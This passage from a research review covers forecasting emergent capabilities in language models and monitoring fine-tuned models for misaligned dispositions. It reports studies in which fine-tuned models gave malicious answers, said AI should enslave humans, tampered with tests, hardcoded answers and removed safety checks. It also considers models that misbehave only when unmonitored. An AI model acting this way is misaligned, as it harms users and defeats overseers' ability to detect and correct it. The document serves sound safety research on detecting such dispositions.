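The proportional rule is useful mainly when the training settings have changed, because earlier runs no longer show when to expect the capability. If the settings are the same, the rule is only slightly more precise than having no alarm.

Howe tested this rule blind on models with a learning rate that none of the earlier runs had used. All five forecasts were right, with multipliers between 1.160 and 1.226, and there were no false alarms. But the ranges were wide, and with only five forecasts, a rule that was right 60% of the time would still get them all right about one time in 13.

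Nobody knows why the proportion is about 84%. Howe hypothesizes that different structures compete for the same training signal. There is some reason to expect the proportion to vary, because in experiments by Singh and colleagues, adding more labels slowed the copying part of the circuit without slowing the matching part. Data that delayed copying but not the previous-token head would lengthen the time between the alarm and the capability.

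Other warning signals don't come at a constant fraction of the time before the change they predict. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measured how much the result of two training steps depends on the order of the batches. On two tasks, this measure rose before grokking in all 26 runs where Xu could compare the times. Slower runs gave warning for a larger share of the time before grokking, up to 90–97%. A signal that appears at nearly the same early step in every run would produce a similar pattern, as Yang's ratio did. Xu's counts cover only runs that grokked, so they don't give a false-alarm rate.

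### Predicting induction before training starts

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider forecast induction without looking inside the model at all. They trained language models with various batch sizes and context lengths, added some Pythia models, and fitted an equation for the number of training updates before induction heads start to form:

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 C^0.62),

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the length of each sequence in tokens. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates by about 23% but increases the number of tokens by about 55%. The number of parameters made no significant difference, in models from 50 million to 7 billion. The correlation between the predicted and actual token counts was 0.986.

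That correlation covers a very wide range of settings, so individual predictions can be inaccurate. The Pythia models were trained on batches of 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, for which the equation predicts that induction will emerge after about 0.8 billion tokens. Howe found almost no sign of induction in them at 1.07 billion tokens and a strong ability at 2.1 billion. The equation gives the right order of magnitude, and developers can use it before training starts.

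Aoyama and colleagues also studied whether induction heads form at all. What matters most is how often a token recurs within a passage and how reliably the same token follows it each time. They generated training text with different values of both and fitted a boundary:

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

For induction to develop, the following token has to repeat about 37% of the time if 10% of positions contain a token that has appeared before, and about 89% of the time if only 1% do. Howe's runs without repetition fall well below this boundary, so their failure to develop induction is expected.

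The equation gives the same answer for every seed, whereas Howe's alarm uses measurements from the run in progress. A developer could use the configuration to decide when to start measuring frequently, then use the precursor to narrow down when the capability will emerge. In the models that Aoyama's team trained, induction emerged at similar times across seeds, so for this capability the configuration provides most of the information about timing. Both methods depend on having observed the same capability emerge in many earlier runs. Nobody has a comparable set of runs for the capabilities that worry safety researchers, and a frontier developer usually trains one model at a time.

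### The grokking forecasters that failed

Howe developed these ways of scoring a forecast on grokking, where they exposed more failures than successes. Howe writes that earlier work had never measured lead time at a controlled false-alarm rate, but one team had reported the two together two months before. Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, tracked how much probability a small transformer gave to the correct answers on 100 training examples. They fitted a simple model to the way these probabilities changed over a short window, and used the size of its errors as the warning signal. The alarm went off when the errors rose far enough above the run's own baseline. They tested it on 5 runs that grokked and 12 that did not:

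| Alarm threshold | Grokking runs detected | False alarms | Median lead in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times the baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 |
| 10 times, in two windows in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 |
| 20 times the baseline | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not reported |

No threshold gave both reliable detection and few false alarms. On another set of seeds, the middle rule detected none of the grokking runs.

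Howe used 466 existing runs of small networks learning modular arithmetic or handwritten digit recognition. Some came from *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (Howe, 2026), in which Howe added a term to the loss that pulls together the network's internal representations of chosen examples. When the chosen examples had the same correct answer, 22 of 30 runs generalised within 50,000 epochs, compared with none of 20 when Howe grouped the examples at random. Other runs held the overall size of the weights fixed, which made networks generalise a median of 8.6 times faster. Across all the runs, interventions changed the time to generalisation by a factor of up to about 100.

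On the digits, a forecaster that combined several signals gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on new seeds, or 60% of the delay between memorising and generalising, with no false alarms on the runs whose learned structure was wrong. But Howe had fitted it only to ordinary runs, and it failed on the runs with interventions. These changed the training method, and the signals that had kept false alarms down stopped working. The forecaster had relied partly on the size of the weights, which is a good guide in ordinary runs, but the interventions allowed networks to generalise at weight sizes where ordinary ones never do.

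A probe that measured only how far the task's structure had formed still gave 4,400 to 16,400 steps of warning. Used alone, though, this kind of signal is prone to false alarms when a network has the right structure but something else prevents it from generalising. Howe got better results by combining the probe with a range of weight sizes at which earlier experiments had shown that networks could generalise. The combination gave 12,400 steps of warning under the same interventions and missed no events. Howe took the range from knowledge of how grokking works and did not fit it to these runs.

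On modular arithmetic, no forecaster kept false alarms to 5% or less. Some blocked runs had formed the complete structure and showed more apparent progress than successful runs did before generalising. Howe also found that thresholds fitted on either task failed on the other.

One of the failed signals needed neither labels nor knowledge of the circuit, which is also the main attraction of the LLC. This signal had given 34,200 steps of warning in the first round of validation, by far the longest lead in the project. Howe then specified what would count as failure and ran a confirmation test with fresh runs. The signal went off in networks that never generalised, and when Howe examined individual runs, he found that it had been responding mostly to the interventions.

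## Working out what the new structure does

The last of the five stages that the local learning coefficient (LLC) marked in the small language model runs from step 17,000 to the end of training, and is the longest and least understood. The loss fell by 0.34 nats during this stage, almost as much as when induction heads formed, so by the end the model gave the correct next token about 1.4 times as much probability, on average, as it had at the start of the stage. Yet Hoogland and colleagues could not find what had changed in the model. *Embryology of a Language Model*, a later paper on the same model by Wang and colleagues, says that the stage's main developmental changes "were not determined".

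The third and fourth stages were easier to explain because researchers already knew about induction heads and had a test for them. Hoogland's team traced the circuit back to the second stage. By then, the heads that would form it had started to read from and write to the same part of the model's activations, although neither their attention patterns nor the model's outputs had measurably changed. But the team could pick out those heads only because they knew what the heads would become.

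The LLC of a whole model shows only that something changed. Measuring each component separately can show where, but Ji and colleagues point out that the LLC and related measurements cannot by themselves show which computation a change reflects. To learn what a component computes, someone has to propose an explanation and test it by intervening on the network. Without that knowledge, a developer has little basis for calling a change dangerous.

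### Following each attention head

In 2024, Wang and colleagues estimated a separate LLC curve for each of the same model's 16 attention heads. The curves looked similar early in training and then diverged.

The team used ablation to find out what each head did. They replaced a head's output with its average and looked for patterns among the 1,000 predictions that worsened most in a large sample of text. Using this method and standard tests of attention patterns, they identified two previous-token heads, two induction heads, a head that attends to the current token, and 11 "multigram" heads. A multigram is a common sequence of tokens that can have gaps, such as "prevent … from". When a clustering algorithm grouped the LLC curves by similarity, the groups matched these types.

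This match was not fully blind, because the team chose the number of groups by eye. The usual statistical checks on that choice were little help with only eight curves per layer. But groups fitted to this run also sorted most heads correctly in three runs with other random seeds, which would be unlikely if the match came from that choice. Still, the curves show only which heads develop alike, and the team named the groups using the ablations and attention tests.

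The team also used the LLC to compare the two induction heads, whose main job they already knew. At the end of training, the heads had almost the same LLC on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher LLC on computer code. The team predicted that this head had specialised in the kinds of repetition common in code. When they ablated each head, the model's predictions that depended most on this one contained more punctuation and special characters. This supports the team's prediction, although they judged the difference by reading examples.

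### A new circuit found from an LLC clue

The same study contains the best evidence that a developmental measurement can lead researchers to a mechanism they didn't know about. Wang's team knew that the two-layer model behaved much like a one-layer model until about the third stage. They reasoned that heads in different layers might then start jointly learning harder multigrams, and that this might displace simpler ones the heads had already learned.

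To check, they estimated each head's LLC on the predictions of a separate one-layer model, which can handle only simple multigrams. From about the third stage, these values fell relative to the values on ordinary text. The fall was unexpectedly large in the multigram heads of the first layer, since ablation suggested that those heads worked on multigrams throughout training. The team suspected that the heads had started passing information to the second layer, and tested this in three ways:

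- They ablated one first-layer head, 0:7, at two checkpoints. At step 8,500 it helped to complete words such as "transactions". By the end of training it helped to match brackets, as did a second-layer head, 1:5.

- They blocked the first-layer multigram heads' influence on head 1:5 while leaving their other effects in place. This made the model worse at closing nested brackets from about the time the team had predicted. By the end of training, it made little difference to brackets that weren't nested.

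- They measured how much the second-layer multigram heads read from the activations that the first-layer ones write to. These scores rose together during the fourth stage.

The LLC provided the clue, and the interventions showed what the heads were doing. The discovery was only partly blind, because the team had chosen the one-layer model to look for this kind of cooperation. They also had a catalogue of what every head did, although some entries were incomplete. For example, they did not fully understand the current-token head, whose connection to the second-layer multigram heads strengthened sharply late in the fourth stage and weakened just as sharply early in the fifth.

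Ablating every head at every checkpoint might also have found much of this. Wang's team report that ablation generally takes less compute than estimating LLCs and separates many of the same types of head. Ablation was worse at picking out one of the induction heads, but better at showing that another head behaved unusually for much of training. That head spread its attention over the spaces between words early on and later became an ordinary multigram head.

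### Patterns shared by many heads

Susceptibilities also show which tokens each head responds to. Baker and colleagues looked for groups of heads whose susceptibilities vary together across tokens. The strongest pattern involved all the heads and mostly separated the beginnings of words from their endings. The next strongest separated the induction circuit from the other heads in all four training runs they examined.

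This is an impressive result for a method that doesn't use a description of the circuit. However, the pattern explained only 1.8% of the variance in the first layer and 0.4% in the second, and the team recognised it by comparing it with the list of heads that earlier work had identified. The third pattern was harder to interpret. It was partly about closing brackets, and the five heads on one side of it included three that ablation had linked to bracket matching. Without the earlier list, this pattern would have been difficult to identify.

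The susceptibilities of individual tokens correlated very little with the effects of ablating the heads. Baker's team take this as a sign that susceptibilities contain new information, but it also means that ablation does not directly confirm them.

*Embryology of a Language Model* follows the patterns through training. For each checkpoint, Wang and colleagues mapped 260,000 tokens in context, placing tokens with similar susceptibilities close together. They coloured the tokens by category, such as word endings, brackets, spaces and repeated sequences. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the repeated sequences separated from the other tokens as the induction circuit formed. The team expected this and had designed one of the categories to show it.

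They then looked for the next most obvious change on the map and found one that nobody had described. By step 9,000, tokens for spaces that followed other spaces had separated from the rest of the space tokens. By the end of training, they formed a protrusion that the team named the "spacing fin". Tokens further out along the fin had more spaces before them, in some cases hundreds. The model had apparently learned to keep track of how many spaces had come before.

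All four training runs produced a spacing fin, although the tokens separated from the main body in only two. The category for spaces made the fin easier to see, but the researchers had not been looking for a mechanism that counts spaces. They cannot fully explain how it works and did not test it by ablation. They also couldn't trace it to a few heads, so in this case they know what kind of text the structure responds to but not where it is in the model.

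Later experiments tested whether changing the training data would change the fin. *Patterning* (2026) compares the original model with one whose fin was stunted by retraining on reweighted data. The models' susceptibilities differed most for space tokens, as they should if the fin is a response to spacing in the data. This is stronger evidence than the map alone, but it relies on the same kind of measurement that revealed the fin, and it doesn't show what the heads compute.

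The fin may also explain a little of the fifth stage. Sometime after step 17,500, it joined a part of the map that contains line breaks. Nobody has shown how much of the 0.34-nat improvement came from better handling of spaces. A tokenizer that treated spaces differently might not have produced the fin.

### 510 groups of tokens

On the maps, people had to spot the patterns and choose the colours. Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, replaced both steps with an algorithm. They measured susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context in Pythia-14M, a model with 14 million parameters, and linked each token to those with the most similar values. The algorithm then searched for groups with a low conductance, which is roughly

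conductance = links leaving the group / all links from its members.

If a group has 100 tokens with 10 links each, and 200 of those 1,000 links lead outside the group, its conductance is 0.2. A random set of tokens has a conductance close to 1.

The algorithm found 510 groups. It often put the same token in different groups when the token had different uses:

| Token | Use in one group | Use in another group |
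|---|---|---|
| * | Multiplication | Marking text for emphasis |
| ( | Before the input of a function, as in f(x) | Before an option in a multiple-choice question |
| 00 | Minutes in a time | Part of a hexadecimal number |

It also grouped different tokens that have the same function, such as "will", "must" and "should" after the subject of a sentence, so the groups reflect more than token identity.

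This is the most blind of the discoveries, because nobody told the algorithm which themes to expect. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 labelled the groups afterwards, and people reviewed the labels. In a random sample of 30 groups, most had a single theme that fitted more than 90% of their tokens. About half of the 510 groups also matched a feature that sparse autoencoders had found in a larger Pythia model. This agreement between two methods is useful but isn't causal evidence, and Gordon's team did not ablate anything to check that the model uses the groups. They also studied only the finished model, so the results don't show when each group formed or whether it formed before a change in behaviour.

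Their theory explains why the groups should have readable themes. Apart from a constant, a token's list of susceptibilities is

χ = Σ sₖ rₖ,

where k runs over patterns in the data, sₖ is how strongly pattern k explains the token, and rₖ is how the model's components respond to that pattern. Two tokens that follow their contexts for similar reasons have similar values of s, so they end up close together. If the model has not learned a pattern, its rₖ should be near zero and the pattern won't pull tokens together. A new group during training could therefore be a sign that the model had learned a new pattern. But the theme describes the pattern in the text, and different mechanisms inside the model could produce the same response to it.

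### From a theme to a disposition

The themes Gordon's team report are mostly about grammar, code and mathematics. Among the examples they chose because they concern meaning, one group of tokens contains months and seasons, and another contains "people" and other words for groups. Suppose a larger model had a group of tokens from passages in which someone lies. The model would need to understand lying to predict a novel or a court transcript, so the group would show that it could recognise or write about deception, but not that it tended to deceive its users.

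A model might be disposed to deceive without having any parts specific to deception. To mislead someone, it has to know the truth, keep track of what the other person believes and write something plausible but false. It uses the same abilities to explain a misunderstanding or write a mystery story. Whether the model is deceptive may depend on when it combines these abilities, which a list of its parts would not show.

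Ji and colleagues' bracket experiment is a harmless example of the difference between an ability and a tendency. Pythia-1B gave the correct closing bracket only about 60% of the time, but it ranked that bracket first among the four types of closing bracket 86% of the time. Most of its errors were opening brackets, which are usually also allowed at that point. The model could often identify the right closing bracket but output an opening one instead. A researcher who fully understood how it identified the right closing bracket would still have to explain why it opened a new one.

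Some dispositions may also appear only in rare contexts. A susceptibility analysis covers only the text that researchers feed into it, and the algorithm needs enough examples to find a group. One of the smaller groups in Pythia-14M, for dashes used as separators, has 60 tokens, or about one in 13,000 of those sampled. If a model misbehaved only when it had evidence that nobody was monitoring it, ordinary web text would probably contain too few passages with such evidence.

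Researchers could recognise the induction circuit because they already had a description of it, but they have no comparable description of a circuit for deceptiveness. The spacing fin shows that identification without a description can be hard even for a behaviour as simple as counting spaces, in a model with only 16 heads. Fine-tuning is a partial exception, because researchers have found sparse autoencoder latents linked to harmful personas without using a misalignment test to select them.

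A correct label can also become out of date. Someone who labelled head 0:7 at step 8,500 would have called it a word-completion head, but by the end of training it was helping to match brackets. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more study of training dynamics, gives other examples. Models rely less on induction heads for a task once they have memorised it in their weights. In another case, units that respond selectively to one kind of input were left over from early training, so their readable behaviour was a poor guide to how the finished model worked. *Position* also notes that when researchers find a circuit in one model, they usually don't know whether it exists in a larger model, a run with another seed or an earlier checkpoint.

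### Whether a localised change narrows the search

Supporters of developmental interpretability can reply that the measurement only has to narrow down where other researchers look, not identify the structure. Analysing a circuit by hand means working on one task and one checkpoint at a time, while a program can measure every component at every checkpoint. Pythia-1B has 144 components and 154 public checkpoints, which make 22,176 combinations. If an alarm pointed to five components at three checkpoints, researchers would have 15 combinations to examine.

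The multigram circuit is the clearest case of this working. Researchers used the LLC to pick out a few first-layer heads and a period of training, then used ablation and related methods to work out what had changed. But that model has only 16 heads, so they could have examined all of them anyway. Narrowing the search would save much more effort in a large model, but the evidence there is less encouraging. In Pythia-1B, the Fisher trace was a poor guide to which components were changing. The gain Fisher was a good guide, but it is close to a mild form of ablation.

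Ji and colleagues point out that when several components share a role, removing any one of them may have little effect because the others compensate. An investigator who ablated only the component named in the alarm could therefore wrongly conclude that it did nothing. Ablating components together helps, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 20 candidate components, there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three.

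None of these studies compared how long researchers took to identify a mechanism with and without the localisation, so how much work it saves is unknown. Identifying the mechanism may not always be necessary, though. If a monitor showed that responses to long runs of spaces had changed, an evaluator could test the model on such text without knowing which heads were involved. A change in responses to passages about computer security would be a good reason to run more hacking tests. This would be enough for the modest version of the 2023 proposal when the new structure is a capability. For a disposition, the evaluator would also have to find the circumstances in which the model acts on it, and the theme of a group of tokens may not indicate what those are.

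## Looking for misaligned dispositions during fine-tuning

To test whether a method can warn of bad dispositions, researchers need to measure a model while it acquires one. The closest available example is emergent misalignment, which researchers can produce by fine-tuning a finished language model, meaning that they train it further on a small, specialised dataset. If the dataset consists of bad answers on one narrow topic, the model sometimes becomes malicious on unrelated topics. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) described this in a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o fine-tuned to write insecure code without telling users about the flaws. On questions unrelated to code, the model wrote that AI should enslave humans and gave malicious advice.

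GPT-4o could already write such things for a villain in a story, so fine-tuning here changes a disposition rather than adding a capability. The runs are short, so researchers can repeat them with different amounts of bad data. The experiments also have good controls. For example, Betley's team found that most of the broad misbehaviour disappears when the training data presents the same insecure code as material for a security course.

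It is still an easy test. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) call their OpenAI study a relatively straightforward audit. They already knew what the bad behaviour was, a grading model could recognise it, and they only had to compare a model before and after a brief fine-tuning. The models also did not appear to hide anything.

### The "toxic persona" in GPT-4o

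Wang and colleagues began with a sparse autoencoder trained on the GPT-4o base model, before OpenAI had turned it into a chat assistant. It split the activations of a middle layer into 2.1 million latents, many with a readable meaning. They then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on insecure code and on wrong advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and searched for the latents behind the change:

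1. They ran the original and the fine-tuned models on 44 questions that tend to bring out misalignment, and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen.

2. They took the top 1,000 and steered the original GPT-4o with each one, which means adding the latent's direction to the model's activations while it answers.

3. They adjusted the strength of the steering for the 40 most promising latents, keeping incoherent answers to 10% or less, and selected the ten that produced the most misalignment.

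4. They read the texts on which each of the ten was most active.

The latent with the strongest effect was number 10 in the ranking. In ordinary web text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chats, it activated on jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards, especially those telling the model to play a character without rules. The team named it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the other nine were related to sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

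Steering provides the causal evidence. Adding the toxic persona latent's direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Steering the original model towards this latent also lowered the loss on every wrong-advice dataset and raised it on almost all the correct ones, which gives a reason why training would amplify the latent. A model can get better at predicting bad advice about cars by acting more like a character who gives bad advice in general.

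OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) describes other latents that became less active after fine-tuning on bad advice. The one whose activation fell most is normally active at the start of the assistant's replies. Restoring it brought the misalignment score below 1% in all the misaligned models, but suppressing latents of this kind often made the original model misaligned only to a limited extent. A monitor that tracked only the villainous character would miss these decreases.

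Wang and colleagues found that the rise in latent 10 perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones among the fine-tuned models they compared. This is limited evidence, because they had used nine of the misaligned models to rank the latents. Two further experiments are more informative.

In the first, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on code that cheats by tampering with its tests or hardcoding the answers. The resulting model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but latent 10 was more active than in a control model trained on honest code. Other tests, however, found that the cheating model was more likely to give confident answers to questions it lacked the tools to answer, and to remove safety checks when they got in the way of a goal. So the latent responded to a kind of misbehaviour that nobody had used to select it.

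In the second result, fine-tuning on human-written answers and code, even harmless examples, sometimes produced a mixture of incoherent and misaligned replies while latent 10 was not very active. The team think this is a different phenomenon, and they may be right, but an alarm based on the latent would have missed the misaligned replies.

### Early in dose, but not in time

The result closest to an early warning comes from an experiment in which the team fine-tuned models on datasets of 6,000 examples and varied the share that was bad. At 5% (300 examples), latent 10 was already substantially more active, while the misalignment score was still 0%. The score stayed at 0% until the bad share reached 25% for health advice (1,500 examples) or 75% for code (4,500 examples).

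Each of these points is a separate model at the end of its own training. The latent therefore appeared at a lower share of bad code than the misbehaviour did, but it may not appear earlier in training. A run on 75% bad code doesn't pass through a stage equivalent to the finished 5% model, and the latent and the misbehaviour might well rise at the same step of that run. The team tracked the latent step by step only while re-aligning a misaligned model with good data, when it fell broadly in line with the misalignment score.

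The scoring may also explain some of the gap. The grader rated each answer from 1 to 5 for malice and counted only a 4 or 5 as misaligned, so slightly nastier answers might not have raised the score. Behaviour also changed early on a narrower test. As the share of bad code rose, the models became more likely than the control model to write vulnerable code before they became more likely to misbehave more broadly.

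The dose result is still useful for checking a finished model or its data. A developer who saw the latent rise after a supposedly harmless fine-tuning would have good reason to inspect the dataset, even if the model passed its tests. But the result doesn't show that the 5% model had a dangerous disposition, or that more training on the same mixture would have produced one.

### Finding the latents without a misalignment test

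The original search depended on questions already known to bring out the bad behaviour. A developer would have no such questions for an unforeseen disposition, so Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking using only 100 examples from each fine-tuning dataset. Latent 10 ranked 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents ranked 45th, 47th and 73rd.

Anyone who read the top 100 of the 2.1 million latents would therefore have come across all four. A person could read that many, and this ranking goes further towards identifying a disposition from a model's internals than the LLC or susceptibilities have so far. However, the ranking averaged over nine datasets that all cause misalignment, and a developer would usually have only one dataset of unknown quality. The reader would also have to recognise which of the 100 mattered. Two of the ten latents selected by the original search did not make the top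 1,000.

Also, only the ranking of latents is unsupervised. To show that a latent causes bad behaviour, someone has to steer the model with it and grade the answers, which requires some idea of what bad behaviour to look for. The team say they don't know how well an unsupervised version of that step would work.

### Timing within a single run

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested the timing directly in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*. Before any fine-tuning, they took four open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters and defined a direction in each model's activations for each of seven traits, such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. The honesty direction, for example, was the average activation under honest instructions minus the average under dishonest ones.

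Every 10 steps during fine-tuning, the monitor measured how far the model's activations on 115 neutral prompts had moved along each of seven directions. A statistical model fitted to earlier runs predicted the misalignment rate from these seven measurements, and the monitor raised an alarm when the prediction exceeded 6%. On new datasets, it missed 1.8% of the checkpoints where the measured misalignment rate was above 6% and raised a false alarm at 2.0% of the others.

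The monitor was accurate but seldom early. In the 24 runs that became misaligned, the alarm came before the behaviour crossed the threshold in 4, at the same checkpoint in 16, and afterwards in 4. The average lead was 0.4 steps. Checkpoints were 10 steps apart, which could hide a lead of a few steps. The team had also fitted the monitor to predict the misalignment rate at the current checkpoint, and one fitted to future behaviour might do better. This is the most direct evidence on timing, and it suggests that the internal shift and the misbehaviour usually happen at about the same time.

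The training loss also contains some of the signal. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that runs which reached a lower loss on the narrow data usually ended up more misaligned. Yet when Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor from the loss alone, it missed 47% of the dangerous checkpoints. These results are compatible because the loss measures how thoroughly a model has learned its dataset. That is informative about misalignment when the dataset is known to be bad, but a model can also reach a low loss on harmless data, such as arithmetic.

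### How widely the effect replicates

A signal tested only on models that become misaligned could be responding to the bad data. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) provide many cases where the same bad data did not cause misalignment. They reproduced the original result in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters on insecure code. They used 240 unfinished sentences, such as "To gain more influence over humans, I would", to compare each model with a copy trained on secure code.

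Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned than their controls with both random seeds. Three did so with one seed but not the other. Six showed no effect with either seed, and the last had results for only one seed, which also showed no effect. Larger models were more susceptible, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and effect strength, but this correlation depends heavily on a few models with more than 200 billion parameters.

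The result is specific to insecure code. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice instead, all 12 models became misaligned on the same test. Many of the test's questions are about harm and safety, so bad medical advice is closer to what it measures. Misalignment also appeared much earlier with medical advice. With insecure code, models learned an average of 93% of the task before misalignment appeared, which makes early stopping possible.

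Whether fine-tuning makes a model misaligned can also depend on the training method. Most of these experiments use LoRA, which keeps the original parameters fixed and trains small added matrices called adapters. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) reports that LoRA on insecure code made Qwen2.5-32B broadly misaligned, while full fine-tuning on the same data did not and instead moved the model's activations away from the misaligned persona.

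Some apparent failures to replicate may be due to how misalignment was measured. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a single misalignment rate depends on the judge, the threshold and the choice of questions, and a low rate can hide large shifts in particular behaviours. Even so, the insecure-code experiments include 16 combinations of model and seed with no detectable misalignment, which would make good negative runs for a persona monitor. If the toxic persona's equivalent rose in all of them, the monitor would be detecting bad training data rather than a misaligned disposition.

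### Hallucination as an early sign

Another proposed warning sign is hallucination, or making up facts. In a workshop paper also titled *Emergent Misalignment*, Park, Chauhan and Liu (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on medical and mathematical questions. They did six runs, one for each subject with normal, mildly misaligned and strongly misaligned answers. They saved a checkpoint every two steps, and a grading model scored each checkpoint from 0 to 100 for hallucination and for "evil", meaning an intention to harm or manipulate.

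In the medical runs with bad data, hallucination rose almost immediately and malicious answers followed. Park and colleagues report a gap of 18 to 22 checkpoints, or 36 to 44 steps. This can't be the gap between the two onsets, because they also report that malicious answers began at steps 14 to 16, so hallucination would have had to start before training did. They report that hallucination began to rise at step 2, which would put the onsets about 12 to 14 steps apart, or six or seven checkpoints. The longer figure may refer to some later point on the two curves.

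The pattern held only in medicine. In mathematics, the hallucination score rose above 60 while the evil score stayed below 1, so an alarm based on hallucination would have been false. Wang and colleagues found a similar problem in GPT-4o, where hallucination increased with any fine-tuning, whether the data were good or bad. In medicine, it is also unsurprising that hallucination came before general malice, since training on false medical claims comes close to teaching a model to make things up.

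The models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained on insecure code allow a rough check in another domain. They measured truthfulness with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Truthfulness fell in 13 combinations of model and seed, and only 5 of these also became misaligned. Another two became misaligned without any significant loss of truthfulness. For the five with both problems, the order can be read from the last step at which each measure was still normal, out of about 40 steps:

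| Model and seed | Truthfulness still normal | Alignment still normal |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 12 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second seed | 3 | 36 |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 36 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, second seed | 32 | 28 |

Truthfulness clearly failed first in only one case. TruthfulQA and the hallucination score are different tests and may differ in sensitivity, but there is little evidence here that models generally become untruthful before they become malicious.

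### Internal signatures that did not replicate

Tracking changes in the weights is closer to the original idea of developmental interpretability than using the persona latent or the trait directions because, unlike them, it would not require someone to say in advance what to look for. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested two such signals. According to the paper, earlier work by Turner and colleagues had found a sharp transition during fine-tuning, in which the size of the gradient spiked and the adapter's weights rotated abruptly as misalignment began.

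To test this, Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B in repeated cycles on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They also ran the cycle in the opposite order. At intervals, they sampled 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions and counted the misaligned ones.

They measured rotation by comparing the adapter's weights v at step t with those five steps before and after. The measure is the cosine of the angle between

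v(t+5) − v(t) and v(t−5) − v(t).

If the weights move in a straight line, these two differences point in opposite directions and the cosine is −1. A right-angle turn gives 0, and a complete reversal gives +1. A transition should therefore appear as a sudden rise from around −1.

The cosine spiked at about step 200 of the first risky phase, but the spike did not match the change in misalignment. In later phases, the model's behaviour changed again without a similar spike, and the cosine rose and fell in waves whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. Gradient size was generally lower on safe data than on risky data and jumped whenever the team switched datasets, but it also had no clear spike that marked the onset of misalignment.

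This is good but not conclusive evidence that the two signals are unreliable. The experiments cover one model and mainly one dataset. The paper also compares the rotation spike from a run with a very small adapter to misalignment rates from a run with a much larger one. Unless the text misreports which runs it compared, the mismatch at step 200 is weaker evidence than it seems.

The cycles also showed how easily the behavioural measure can mislead. A difference in answer length made the model seem to resist a second round of misalignment after it had seen safe advice. The safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the resistance disappeared once the team made the lengths similar. An internal signal found for this "resistance" would have been a signal for answer length.

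### Old structure with a new use

The failure of the weight signals makes more sense if fine-tuning creates little new structure. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) tested this on Qwen2.5-14B before any misaligned fine-tuning. The model processed the same answers once after instructions describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after instructions describing the speaker as careful. For each of four topics, the difference in activations gave a small set of persona directions, and these sets overlapped about 657 times as much as random ones would.

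Nadaf then blocked the persona directions throughout a fine-tuning run. The share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, whereas blocking random directions made no difference. Adding the persona directions to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. So the structure existed before fine-tuning, and the bad data only made the model use it more. The structure's location may also be fairly consistent across models. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads by their link to misalignment in several fine-tuned models, and three of the top five were in the same positions in all of them.

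This is a real example of the problem implied by the reviewer's objection to the 2023 proposal. A transition detector would have missed the turn to malice, because the structure presumably formed in pre-training, where it helped the model predict fiction. The LLC might not have helped either. Nadaf found that a loss based on the model's behaviour rises as the square of the distance along the persona directions, as it does along random directions, so each direction would add the usual 1/2 to the LLC. The loss rises more steeply along the persona directions, which curvature would show, but Nadaf did not track this through training.

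Nadaf did find one early signal. The first update of fine-tuning already pushed the model slightly towards misaligned answers on unrelated questions. The size of this push on each question correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with how far the model's preferences had moved at later checkpoints, up to step 375. But the first update on harmless chat pushed slightly harder in the same direction than the first update on insecure code. A developer could therefore use the signal to predict on which questions the model's preferences will shift most, but not to determine whether the data are dangerous.

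Most of the successful signals in these experiments therefore monitor a known feature. Someone first identifies a direction for a toxic persona or a trait, and the monitor then measures how active it is. The signals that failed to replicate, weight rotations and gradient sizes, are developmental in the 2023 sense because they need no description of what might form. Hallucination is a behaviour, so tracking it is evaluation. None of the experiments tracked the LLC or susceptibilities while a model became misaligned, or followed the persona structure back through pre-training to see when it formed.

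### Modelling motives over training

Developmental cognitive interpretability, a newer agenda, tries to track dispositions without identifying the circuits behind them. It describes a model in terms of motives, goals and beliefs, and treats these as hidden quantities that training changes. It aims to predict them from the training process alone, and then to predict the model's behavior in new situations.

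Its proposers have tried this on small networks that navigate mazes. They trained each network to reach one kind of object and then another, such as black plus signs followed by red circles. Afterwards they put two objects in a maze and recorded which one the network went for. There were 24 combinations of colour and shape, which make 276 possible pairs. Giving each combination a single value, v, was enough to predict the choices well, using the rule

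probability of choosing A over B = e^(v_A) / (e^(v_A) + e^(v_B)).

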